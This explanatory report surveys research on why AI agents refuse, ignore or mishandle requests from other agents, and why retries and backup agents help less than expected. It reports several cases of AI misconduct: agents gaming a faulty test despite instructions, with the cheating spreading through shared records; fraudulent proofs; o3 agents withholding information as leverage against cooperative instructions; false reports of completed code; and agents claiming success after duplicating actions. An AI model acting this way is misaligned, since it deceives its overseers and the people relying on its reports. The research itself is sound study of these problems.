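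Memory and retrieved documents work the same way. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if these have changed since the last call, the caller hasn't really repeated the request, even if it sent the same words. Other agents can also add to this hidden text. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, warn that a message in ordinary language can "reprogram" the agent that reads it.

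Even a harmless earlier exchange can change an agent's answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 60 questions to nine commercial models in August 2026. Each question asked for a negative opinion about some class of institution, such as which one was worst at admitting its mistakes. Jordan asked each question ten times at the start of a conversation and ten times after a neutral factual question on the same topic. All nine models were less willing to answer after the neutral question, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. A neutral question had no such effect on prompts from public benchmarks, so even a caller that knew the receiver's whole history would have trouble predicting how that history would affect the answer.

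### Trained refusals and silent updates

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. A model responds consistently when a request is clearly allowed or clearly prohibited, but small details can change its response to a borderline one. An address change is normally clearly allowed, but it may be borderline if the customer's account shows signs of fraud.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, partial help and full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got answers in more than one category. At temperature zero, with only the seed changing, 5% to 12% still did, although some of that variation came from the judge, which occasionally labeled identical answers differently.

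Answers were least stable where the rule is unclear. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers fell in the same category. By that test, 89% of requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none involving self-harm.

The models in Larsen's study had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and large commercial models may be steadier. Jordan took harmless requests that six commercial models had refused once and sent each request four more times. Between 1.9% and 15.0% of the requests got a mixture of refusals and answers. These figures depend heavily on how one counts answers that the two judge models disagreed about, but even under the loosest rule, which raises them to between 22% and 35%, most refusals were stable.

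A refusal may come from a filter run by the provider, which stops some requests before or while the model answers. Among Jordan's 7,664 test prompts, the provider's filter stopped 794 requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused 790.

Refusals can also depend on details that a programmer would not think of as part of the request. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes prompts to Claude Fable 5.1 that contained the same forty digits, either run together or separated by spaces. None of the attempts with the digits run together ended in a refusal, but 44% of those with spaces did. Four re-checks in November drew no refusals, perhaps because the provider had changed something in the meantime.

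Callers often can't tell whether a provider has updated an agent, because the name of a model or an agent usually refers to whatever version the provider is running that day. This was true of eight of the nine model names in Jordan's study, so anyone who repeats the experiment will be testing the current versions. An update to an agent can change how it interprets every request, unlike an update behind a web service's fixed interface. It also makes the caller's record of past results a poorer guide to future results.

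### What the receiver has seen other agents do

Receivers that work in teams often read one another's work, which can change how they treat a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

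All the agents used the same model and had the same rule. Of those working alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

The record may have affected agents in two ways, by suggesting that cheating was allowed and by showing them how to do it. To separate these, Vaid changed only the record's description of the cheat. Adding that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Apparent permission therefore explains part of the effect, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

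Models differed greatly. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The task also mattered. Vaid planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

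Cheating has also spread outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one of the agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to make an unproven statement trivially true. The platform added its fraudulent proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them. What caused the cheating is harder to establish in such cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents that picked up exploits from a message board probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

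The agents' shared record is also part of the state that a caller can't see. Suppose a courier's agents keep a common log, and it shows that one of them skipped an identity check and nobody objected. The next agent may deviate in the same way, accepting an address change without the check and reporting success.

### Noise and discretion

A thought experiment can separate these causes. If the same request is sent again while the model version, the full text that the model reads, its tools and its environment stay fixed, any variation in the answer is noise. If the answer changes only when one of those things changes, the receiver is responding to its hidden state, and this is where it exercises discretion.

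| Cause | Noise or discretion | What could reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Noise | A lower temperature |
| Server load | Noise | Calculations that don't depend on batch size |
| Ambiguous request | Noise if chance picks the reading, discretion if instructions or memory do | Clearer wording, or a question from the receiver |
| Owner's instructions, memory and interests | Discretion | Disclosure of the conditions for acceptance |
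| Trained refusal | Discretion in applying the policy, noise in flips at its edge | A published policy |
| Model update | Neither; it changes how the receiver treats all later requests | Fixed versions, or notice of changes |
| Other agents' conduct | Discretion | Disclosure of what the receiver can read |

Hydari and Iqbal observe that the model's output is fully determined once the seed and the numerical conditions are fixed as well. In that sense, noise is also a kind of hidden state. But knowing the seed wouldn't explain the receiver's response or give a caller a practical way to predict it. By contrast, a caller can understand an instruction to refuse changes after noon and plan around it.

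### How much could disclosure help?

An invented example shows how to measure the two parts. Let A be 1 if the courier's agent accepts a request and 0 if it doesn't, and let H be the agent's hidden state, here the parcel's location, which the caller can't see. In 80% of cases the parcel is in the depot, and the agent accepts with probability 0.95. In the other 20% the parcel is on the van, and the agent accepts with probability 0.10.

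Overall acceptance is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which here is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716. The law of total variance splits this into a part due to the hidden state and a part that remains once the hidden state is known:

```
Var(A) = Var(E[A | H]) + E[Var(A | H)]

Var(E[A | H]) = 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.78)² + 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.78)² = 0.1156
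E[Var(A | H)] = 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.90      = 0.0560
```

About two thirds of the variance, 0.1156 out of 0.1716, comes from the hidden state. To the caller, the agent seems to turn down 22% of requests at random, but most of this unpredictability comes from the caller not knowing the agent's reasons. If the courier disclosed where the parcel was and what rule applied, the average squared error of the caller's best forecast would fall from 0.1716 to 0.0560. The agent would still accept 78% of requests, so disclosure alone makes a receiver more predictable but not more reliable. However, a caller that knows the rule can send its request before the van leaves.

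The size of the hidden part will vary in practice, but the computer-use experiments suggest that chance isn't the only reason results differ. With the original instructions, GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of runs and solved 45.4% of tasks in all three runs. Let p be its chance of success on a given task. If runs are independent, the average of p is 0.576 and the average of p³ is 0.454. Since p² is never smaller than p³, the variance of p across tasks must be at least 0.454 − 0.576² = 0.122. The total variance is 0.576 × 0.424 = 0.244, so at least half of it came from differences between tasks rather than luck on a particular run. A caller can see which task it is setting, so this isn't strictly hidden state, but it does show that a caller could forecast an agent's results much better by learning what they depend on.

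Disclosure has to be accurate to achieve this. Suppose the courier's system reports the parcel's location but is wrong one time in ten, wherever the parcel is. The report then removes only about 0.062 of the variance, just over half of what a perfect report would. A model's own account of what it would do may be even less accurate. Jordan asked Opus 5 to write 40 questions that it would refuse, and only nine passed the test for refusal. Another model, shown examples of what Opus 5 had declined and answered, wrote 40 questions, of which 28 passed. A caller should therefore prefer the owner's written rules, or a record of past decisions, to the agent's predictions about itself.

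The remaining 0.0560 would still be present even if the caller knew the parcel's location and the rule exactly. The courier could make its agent repeatable by using temperature zero and calculations whose results don't depend on batch size. But a repeatable agent can still answer differently if the request contains an extra space, so a caller that hasn't sent exactly that text before won't know which answer it will get.

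## How often do agents decline, ignore or depart from each other's requests?

How often agents decline, ignore or depart from each other's requests depends mostly on the model and on how closely the agents' work overlaps. In experiments with models from 2025, agents answered between 45% and nearly all of each other's requests for information that they lost nothing by sharing. Pairs of coding agents from the same year succeeded little more than half as often as one agent doing both jobs. With models from 2026, the gap between pairs and single agents is small in one set of tests and still large in another.

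Few of these failures were outright refusals. More often, the receiver didn't reply, or it agreed and then produced work that didn't fit the caller's.

### Sharing information at no cost

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to remove every reason for an agent to refuse a request. They put ten agents in a simulated company for 20 rounds and divided 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four particular pieces, most of them held by other agents. A public directory showed who had what. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks, without limit or penalty, and it kept a copy of whatever it sent.

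An agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted itself:

```
R_i = Σ_t r · x_{i,t}        W = Σ_j R_j
```

Here R_i is agent i's revenue, r is the value of a task ($10,000), x is the number of tasks that i submits in round t, and W is the whole group's revenue. Every agent had instructions to maximise W and to cooperate. Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's revenue, but it raises W if it helps the recipient finish a task. An agent that follows its instructions should therefore always send, while a selfish agent has no reason to send or to withhold.

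For comparison, a simple program requested every missing piece, sent everything others asked for, and submitted each task as soon as it could. A request in one round leads to a finished task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds, and the program averaged 204.

Yadav and colleagues then ran eight models from 2025, five times each. All ten agents in a run used the same model. The last three columns of the table give completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

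| Model | Requests answered | Tasks completed | Tasks completed if the system makes all requests | Tasks completed if the system answers all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108.1% | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.7% | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77.0% | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
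| o3 | 60.1% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |

The first column is the number of truthful replies divided by the number of requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeds 100% because its agents also sent pieces nobody had asked for. A rate near 100% therefore doesn't prove that every request got an answer.

A low rate doesn't prove that agents refused, either. Some replies may have come too late, and some requests no longer needed a reply because another agent had already supplied the piece. In a version with 20 agents, even the perfectly cooperative program scored only 85%. The rates are also uncertain, because Yadav and colleagues give different figures for the same 20-round setting when comparing shorter and longer runs: 70.5% for o3-mini, 48.1% for o3 and 55.4% for GPT-5-mini.

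More capable models did not complete more tasks. The correlation between a model's rating on a public leaderboard and its output was only 0.16, although eight models were too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

### Unwilling or unable?

An agent may finish few tasks because other agents don't share, or because it asks for the wrong things and forgets to submit its work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent every useful request and the agents had to answer. In the other, the agents had to make the requests and the system answered them all truthfully.

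When the system answered its requests, o3 reached 94.9% of the optimum, so it could clearly ask for information and use it. When the system made the requests and copies of o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99.1%. Unlike o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information well but asked for it badly.

The agents also wrote down private thoughts in each round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip". The researchers concluded that the models that shared little did so as a deliberate strategy, not because they misunderstood the goal.

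Some of the withholding may instead have come from agents misreading the rules. The instructions said to "transfer" information and never mentioned that the sender keeps a copy. Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which makes sense only if sending means giving something up. An agent had to notice for itself, after sending a piece, that it still had it. The instructions also listed every agent's revenue in dollars, which may have made the exercise look like a contest. Clearer instructions might fix the misreading, but a receiver that understands the rules and still bargains would need a different incentive.

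### The puzzle of o3-mini

In the ordinary version, o3-mini's agents answered 94.6% of requests and completed 103 tasks. When the system made the requests for them, they completed only 35 tasks, 17.2% of those possible, even though half the work had been done for them.

Part of the explanation is that a response rate doesn't measure how many requests there are. In the ordinary version, o3-mini's agents exchanged about 450 messages per run, compared with about 1,570 for the perfectly cooperative program. They could answer nearly every request because they made so few. When the system made the requests, the total rose to roughly 820 messages and the response rate fell to 76.5%.

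That fall compounds because a task needs all four of its pieces. If an agent needs all four from others and each request succeeds independently, it gets them all 80% of the time at the first rate (0.946⁴), but only 34% of the time at the second (0.765⁴). The agents also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95.4%. Multiplying 0.34 by 0.607 gives 21%, close to the 17.2% they achieved. The match is partly luck, since this calculation ignores second attempts and pieces that the agent already holds.

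Yadav and colleagues count o3-mini among the models that withhold information, but their evidence is weak. They used automated requests to isolate sharing, yet the agents also submitted less of their finished work, which has nothing to do with sharing. And only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained phrases about withholding or leverage.

Overload is a better explanation, although the researchers didn't test it directly. A similar pattern appeared when they doubled the number of agents to 20 without automating anything: o3-mini's response rate fell to 80.4%, and its agents submitted only 46.8% of the tasks that were ready. If the ordinary response rate was really the lower figure of 70.5%, the agents were already leaving many requests unanswered, and the unsubmitted work has to explain more of the drop. Either way, a caller shouldn't rely on a response rate measured while the receiver had little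 to do.

### What made agents share more

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes on all eight models. One was to tell the agents explicitly to request everything they needed from the agents who had it, send what others requested, and submit each task as soon as they could. This doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 82.6% and DeepSeek-R1's by 78.0%.

The procedure worked even though not all agents became more responsive. The response rate of o3 fell slightly, to 56.5%. DeepSeek-R1 answered only 56.9% of requests but completed 166 tasks, about four fifths of the optimum. This is probably because agents now asked several holders for the same piece, so one holder's silence mattered less. Asking several agents helps only when more than one has what the caller needs, which isn't the case for a change to a courier's own records.

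Another change gave agents a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece they sent. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, and raised GPT-5-mini's by 74.5%. It made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared most of what others requested. The bonus gives even a selfish agent a reason to reply. A penalty for not replying might do the same, but the receiver would have to be subject to it before the request arrives.

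The last change hid the other agents' revenues, along with public notices and the agent's own earlier thoughts. Output rose by 48.8% for GPT-5-mini and 29.4% for o3-mini. It fell by 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, but that model's results varied so much between runs that the drop may be chance. The researchers removed all three things at once, so it is unclear which of them had been lowering output.

### Two agents working on one program

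*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make their work fit together, which is harder than sending each other information. Each of its 652 programming tasks asks two agents to add one feature apiece to the same program. The agents work on separate copies and can't see each other's changes, but they can exchange messages at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. They had written joint solutions beforehand to check that the features were compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflicted.

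One agent adding both features succeeded much more often than two agents adding one feature each. GPT-5 succeeded 48% of the time alone and 28% in a pair, compared with 47% and 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% and 14% for MiniMax-M2. All three models date from 2025.

Pairs of agents that could message each other passed the tests no more often than pairs that could not. Messages took up to 20% of the agents' actions and made their edits collide less often.

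Larger groups did worse still. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time, two would succeed together about 69% of the time, three 57% and four 47%. The actual results for three and four agents were well below that, which suggests that the extra agents also interfered with each other's work. But the sample is small, and its tasks come from only three groups of related features.

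Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed runs by their main symptom. Both agents had built the same thing in 33.2% of these runs, and they had chosen incompatible designs in 29.7%. An agent had left a direct question or request unanswered in 8.7%. None of the ten symptom categories was outright refusal.

But a receiver can reject a request while appearing to discuss it. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), quotes one such exchange. An agent warned its partner not to add a certain section header and data type because that would create a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that data type. The merged program kept the partner's version, which contained an error, and failed its tests.

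### How often do agents break promises?

In another failed run, an agent promised to add two settings, fallback_processor and max_batch_size, to a constructor (the code that sets up a new object), the documentation and the starting values. It later ticked off both settings as added at line 26. After the merge, the constructor had only fallback_processor, and the tests failed with an error when they used max_batch_size.

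The partner had not questioned the report, and couldn't have checked it because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the program. Khatua and colleagues class this as a broken commitment. The missing setting doesn't prove that the first agent never wrote it, since a merge can also drop code. Either way, the partner had planned around both settings, and one was missing.

Khatua and colleagues report that broken commitments make up 3.7% of symptoms, but they identify commitment as the cause of 32% of the 50 failed runs they read themselves.

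The lower figure counts only runs in which a false report of completion was the main visible problem. The shares of the ten symptoms add up to about 100%, so each run counts once. If a broken promise led both agents to write the same function, the run may appear under duplicated work instead.

The higher figure counts underlying causes and uses a broader definition, which includes agents that never made a promise specific enough to check. Two other closely related symptoms are claims that the partner couldn't verify (4.3%) and insertion points that an agent didn't use as agreed (1.5%). Adding these to the 3.7% gives only 9.5%. Most of the remaining commitment failures probably appear in the list as duplicated work or incompatible designs.

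Chance may also account for some of the difference. The 32% is 16 runs out of 50, and a sample of that size is consistent with a true share from about 21% to 46%. It also depends on the researchers' reading of each run, whereas they checked GPT-5's symptom labels against human labels and found 96% agreement. Neither of the figures being compared measures how often an agent breaks a promise, because both leave out the successful runs, in which agents presumably kept many of their promises.

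### Results with models from 2026

The benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), reports a May 2026 rerun of the same tasks with GPT-5.5. A single agent passed 56% of the tasks and a pair passed 51%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The newer model may account for only part of the improvement, because the setup had changed too. The agents now shared a version-control system and could fetch each other's changes. This led both agents in 32% of pairs to submit identical code, usually containing only one of the two features. Teams with a shared task list, a shared notepad and a lead agent that combined the work passed 61% of tasks. In a smaller test, the full team passed 31 of 50 tasks, but only 15 of 46 without the notepad and 20 of 48 without the task list. There are no results for GPT-5 with these tools, so the model's share of the improvement is unknown.

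*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that again found a large gap. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 cases in which two developers who don't know about each other each give a request to their own agent. In 50 cases, both requests change the same code in ways that clash unless someone combines them carefully. In the other 35, the two changes have to agree on an interface, such as the format for passing data between two parts of the program.

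In one conflict, the first developer wanted stricter rules for valid names, and the second wanted an option to accept names with dots in them. Both agents changed the same function, and each version passed its own tests. The combined version failed its tests, although a single function could have met both requests.

A single agent given both requests succeeded in 62% of the clashing cases and 86% of the others. Two agents that didn't know about each other succeeded in 16% and 57%. Telling them that another agent was at work made no significant difference. When they could also exchange messages at set points, they succeeded in 22% and 71%, or 32% and 77% with a different message system. Six combinations of open models and agent software showed the same pattern. Their average success on clashing requests fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two.

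The agents mostly discussed the right things but often didn't read each other's messages. About a third of messages went unread, and recipients read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. They ignored requests by not reading them, but this doesn't seem to reflect unwillingness. The agents checked for messages mainly at the beginning and end of their work, and more than a quarter of messages arrived after the recipient had finished.

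In the clashing cases, 59% of conversations ended in an explicit agreement on specific names, data formats or a division of the work, but 61% of the runs with such an agreement still produced conflicting edits. Mediratta and colleagues found that the agents had often tried to follow the agreement. Sometimes both wrote the agreed design but used different variable names or quotation marks, and sometimes each left the merging to the other.

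Agents did much better when each could read the other's request in full. Success rose to 56% in the clashing cases and 83% in the others, close to the results for a single agent. The request disclosed only one part of the other agent's hidden state, its goal, and many agents used this information to agree on which of them would edit the disputed code.

Working in turn also helped, with success rates of 54% and 77%, but it led to another kind of failure. In 23% of hand-offs on clashing requests, the second agent deleted at least half of the lines the first had added. The first developer's request then succeeded in only 37% of runs, compared with 73% when the second agent deleted less. Access to the edit history doubled the share of hand-offs with such deletions, from 15% to 30%. Judging from their transcripts, the agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task.

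Mediratta and colleagues chose cases that require coordination, so these figures describe what happens when requests clash or depend on each other. They don't show how often such requests arise in ordinary software development.

### Work that comes back changed

A receiver can also do what the caller asked but damage something else. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes tests of 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from computer code to music notation. The best models of early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions.

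Spread evenly over 20 interactions, a 25% loss would be about 1.4% per interaction, since 0.986^20 is about 0.75. But the errors were few and severe, so a caller that checks the first few edits may find nothing wrong. The models gave no sign of the damage. Similarly, a courier's agent might change an address correctly but delete the delivery instructions, and a caller that checked only the address would miss the deletion.

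*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tested agents with different roles in a simulated business and found that they often passed on tasks without the necessary information. The receiver then asked for it or stalled. In one case, the receiver sensibly asked for the text of an article, but the job failed because the calling process ended and nothing on the caller's side could answer. In another case, a model reported that it lacked the content and used generic text instead.

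A request can also change before it reaches the receiver. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined systems in which one agent passes a user's question to another agent that does the searching. The first agent often added details that the user had not given. For books published after the model's cutoff date, every author's name it added was wrong. The second agent may then search for the wrong book, and it can't notice the mistake because it never sees the user's words. A single agent that does its own searching makes similar guesses, but it can check them against the original question and its earlier results.

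An agent that reinterprets a request can pass the altered version on when it delegates part of the job. For example, a shop might ask a courier's agent to "use the new address from now on", and that agent might tell a warehouse agent to send all parcels and invoices there. The warehouse agent may then follow its instructions perfectly and still do something the shop never asked for, because the courier's agent reinterpreted the request where neither the shop nor the warehouse could see it.

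### Copies of one model, and owners who don't compete

Most of these experiments paired an agent with copies of itself, but requests between companies will often go from one model to a different one. The o3 agents that withheld information, for example, dealt only with other o3 agents, so the results don't show how o3 would treat a request from Gemini. Copies may understand each other more easily because they tend to interpret words the same way. They may also make the same mistake at the same time, such as each leaving the merging to the other.

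*Collaboration Gap* (2026) tested 32 models alone, with copies of themselves and with other models. Many that did well alone did much worse when they had to collaborate. Letting the stronger model start the work before handing over to a weaker one removed much of that drop, so the order in which agents work can matter as much as which agents they are.

The experiments provide even less evidence about agents whose owners have opposing interests. In the simulated company, nobody lost anything by sharing. In the first coding tests, both agents needed the merged program to work. The two developers in the later tests had separate goals, but one program could satisfy both of them. None of the receiving agents was in the position of a courier's agent, whose owner loses money if it accepts an address change once the parcel is on the van.

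Because o3 sent more when replies earned a bonus, it might send less when they cost money. Response rates between companies would then be lower than in the simulated company. The coding results may instead overstate the problem, because the researchers chose tasks in which the two agents' work was likely to collide. A shop therefore can't use any of these figures to predict how often a particular courier's agent will turn down its requests.

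## Why do retries and backups help less, and what should a caller do instead?

When a web service fails, programmers usually resend the request or send it to a backup. Both remedies work best when failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Lost network messages are roughly independent, but an agent's refusals usually aren't, because the reason for a refusal often persists.

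### Retrying when nothing has changed

The courier's agent in the earlier example accepts 78% of address changes: 95% if the parcel is in the depot (80% of cases) and 10% if it is on the van. If every attempt were a fresh draw at that rate, three attempts would all fail only about 1% of the time (0.22³). But the parcel stays where it is between attempts, so the two cases need separate sums:

```
P(at least one acceptance in three attempts)
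  = 0.8 × (1 − 0.05³) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.90³)
  ≈ 0.800 + 0.054
  ≈ 0.85
```

Each refusal makes it more likely that the parcel is on the van. By Bayes' rule, the first refusal raises that probability from 20% to 82%, so a second attempt has a 25% chance of success, and a third has 11% if the second is also refused. Three attempts therefore raise the overall chance of success from 78% to about 85%, where independent failures would give about 99%. Reaching 99% would take 29 attempts.

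Retries remove noise. If the parcel is in the depot, three attempts raise the chance of acceptance from 95% to 99.99%, so one retry makes sense after an unexplained refusal. More retries can do harm. If the parcel is on the van, the courier's rule is to refuse, but three attempts produce an acceptance 27% of the time. A caller that keeps asking until the agent wrongly accepts may get a promise that the driver can't keep.

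### Success on every attempt

An average success rate doesn't show how much retries will help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe two measures that do. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts at the same task. Pass^k, which a 2024 benchmark called τ-bench introduced, is the probability of success in all k. If p_i is the chance of success on task i, then over a set of tasks:

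```
pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k
pass^k = average of p_i^k
```

The courier's agent succeeds at least once in three attempts on 85% of requests (pass@3) and succeeds all three times on 69% (pass^3). If every request had the same 78% chance of success, those figures would be 99% and 47%. When failures cluster on particular requests, an agent is more consistent, but retrying helps less.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each agent tried each task 20 times, and a program checked the final records for missing, wrong or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts and completed 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. If Opus 5's chance of success were 66.5% on every task,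 it would have completed only 0.03% of them all 20 times, so its successes must be heavily concentrated in particular tasks.

The 47.5% applies to a caller that repeats the same task. If a shop sent 20 different requests, drawn at random from tasks like these, all 20 would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Retries look very useful in this benchmark, which restored the original records before each attempt. A courier's database isn't reset between attempts, so a caller that retries has to recognise which attempt worked and clean up after the others.

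Which agent is better may depend on whether the caller can test several attempts and discard the bad ones. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar software projects, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A caller that can test several attempts would therefore do better with Opus 5.5, but Astra's consistency matters more if the caller gets only one.

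Retries may also help less when the model is stronger. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, at finding the causes of software failures. Switching to Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share solved in some attempts but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Most of the cases that Sol gets wrong are therefore ones it gets wrong in all three attempts.

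### Second opinions from similar models

A caller can also ask a different agent to check the first one's answer or take over the job. This helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

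A majority vote can then be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting doesn't identify which one.

If every pair of votes has a correlation ρ, then N votes are worth only as much as this number of independent ones, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026):

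```
N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)
```

At a correlation of 0.3, for example, 15 votes are equivalent to about 2.9 independent votes. Adding more voters cannot raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Voting, or taking the most common of several answers, works better when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the correct answer can then win with less than half the votes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points from voting on school mathematics problems, which have many possible wrong answers. An instruction such as "Use my office from now on" has only two or three plausible readings, and similar models will probably favour the same one. The customer can clarify what the instruction meant better than a second model can.

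Switching to another receiver after a refusal has the same problem. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Likewise, if three banks' agents all refuse an address change because of signs of fraud, they may be right. A backup is most useful if it differs from the first receiver in whatever caused the failure. For an address change, that could be the courier's ordinary web form or its telephone desk.

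### Chains of agents

Errors compound when agents pass work along. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives the example of three agents in a row, each right 85% of the time. If their failures are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time (0.85³).

The chain's true success rate can be higher or lower than that figure. It is 85% if the three agents always fail on the same requests, and only 55% if they never fail on the same request. It is also higher if later agents repair earlier mistakes. If a check after each step catches half of the errors and the caller corrects those, each step is right 92.5% of the time and the whole chain 79%. But if the 85% was measured on clean inputs, it may be too high for the second and third agents, which have to work with whatever the previous one produced.

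Retries can't fix most of these errors because nothing triggers a retry. Mittal uses the term "confident-wrong" for an answer that is fluent and well-formed but incorrect, with no sign of doubt. A caller that receives such an answer gets no error or timeout, so it passes the answer on.

### When the first attempt has already done something

Repeating a request is most dangerous when the first attempt worked, or half worked, and the caller doesn't know. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents cause duplicates in this way, across nine models and 25,930 runs. The agents used simulated services for tasks such as charging customers, sending emails and opening support tickets, with instructions to do everything exactly once. Li introduced faults and counted the real effects in a ledger that the agents couldn't see.

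In the textbook case, where a service had done the work but its reply got lost, the six strongest models looked up the record before trying again and caused a duplicate only 0.5% of the time. Two weaker models caused duplicates 18% of the time. But when the first request was still in progress, the strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of runs. They checked the record, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original went through as well. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent never saw an error that could have prompted it to check.

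Li proved that lookups alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose the first request has failed in one case and is only slow in another. Until the slow request takes effect, the caller sees the same thing in both cases. If the caller would resend a failed request within ten minutes, it will also resend a slow one that takes longer than that to go through, which creates a duplicate.

Waiting helps if the service has a known maximum delay. When every slow request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour led to exactly one effect in only 84% of runs.

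Agents rarely noticed that they had duplicated an action. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Retries that ordinary software makes automatically, before the agent sees the error, cut the share of runs in which the request took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%. A caller should therefore switch them off for any request that isn't safe to repeat.

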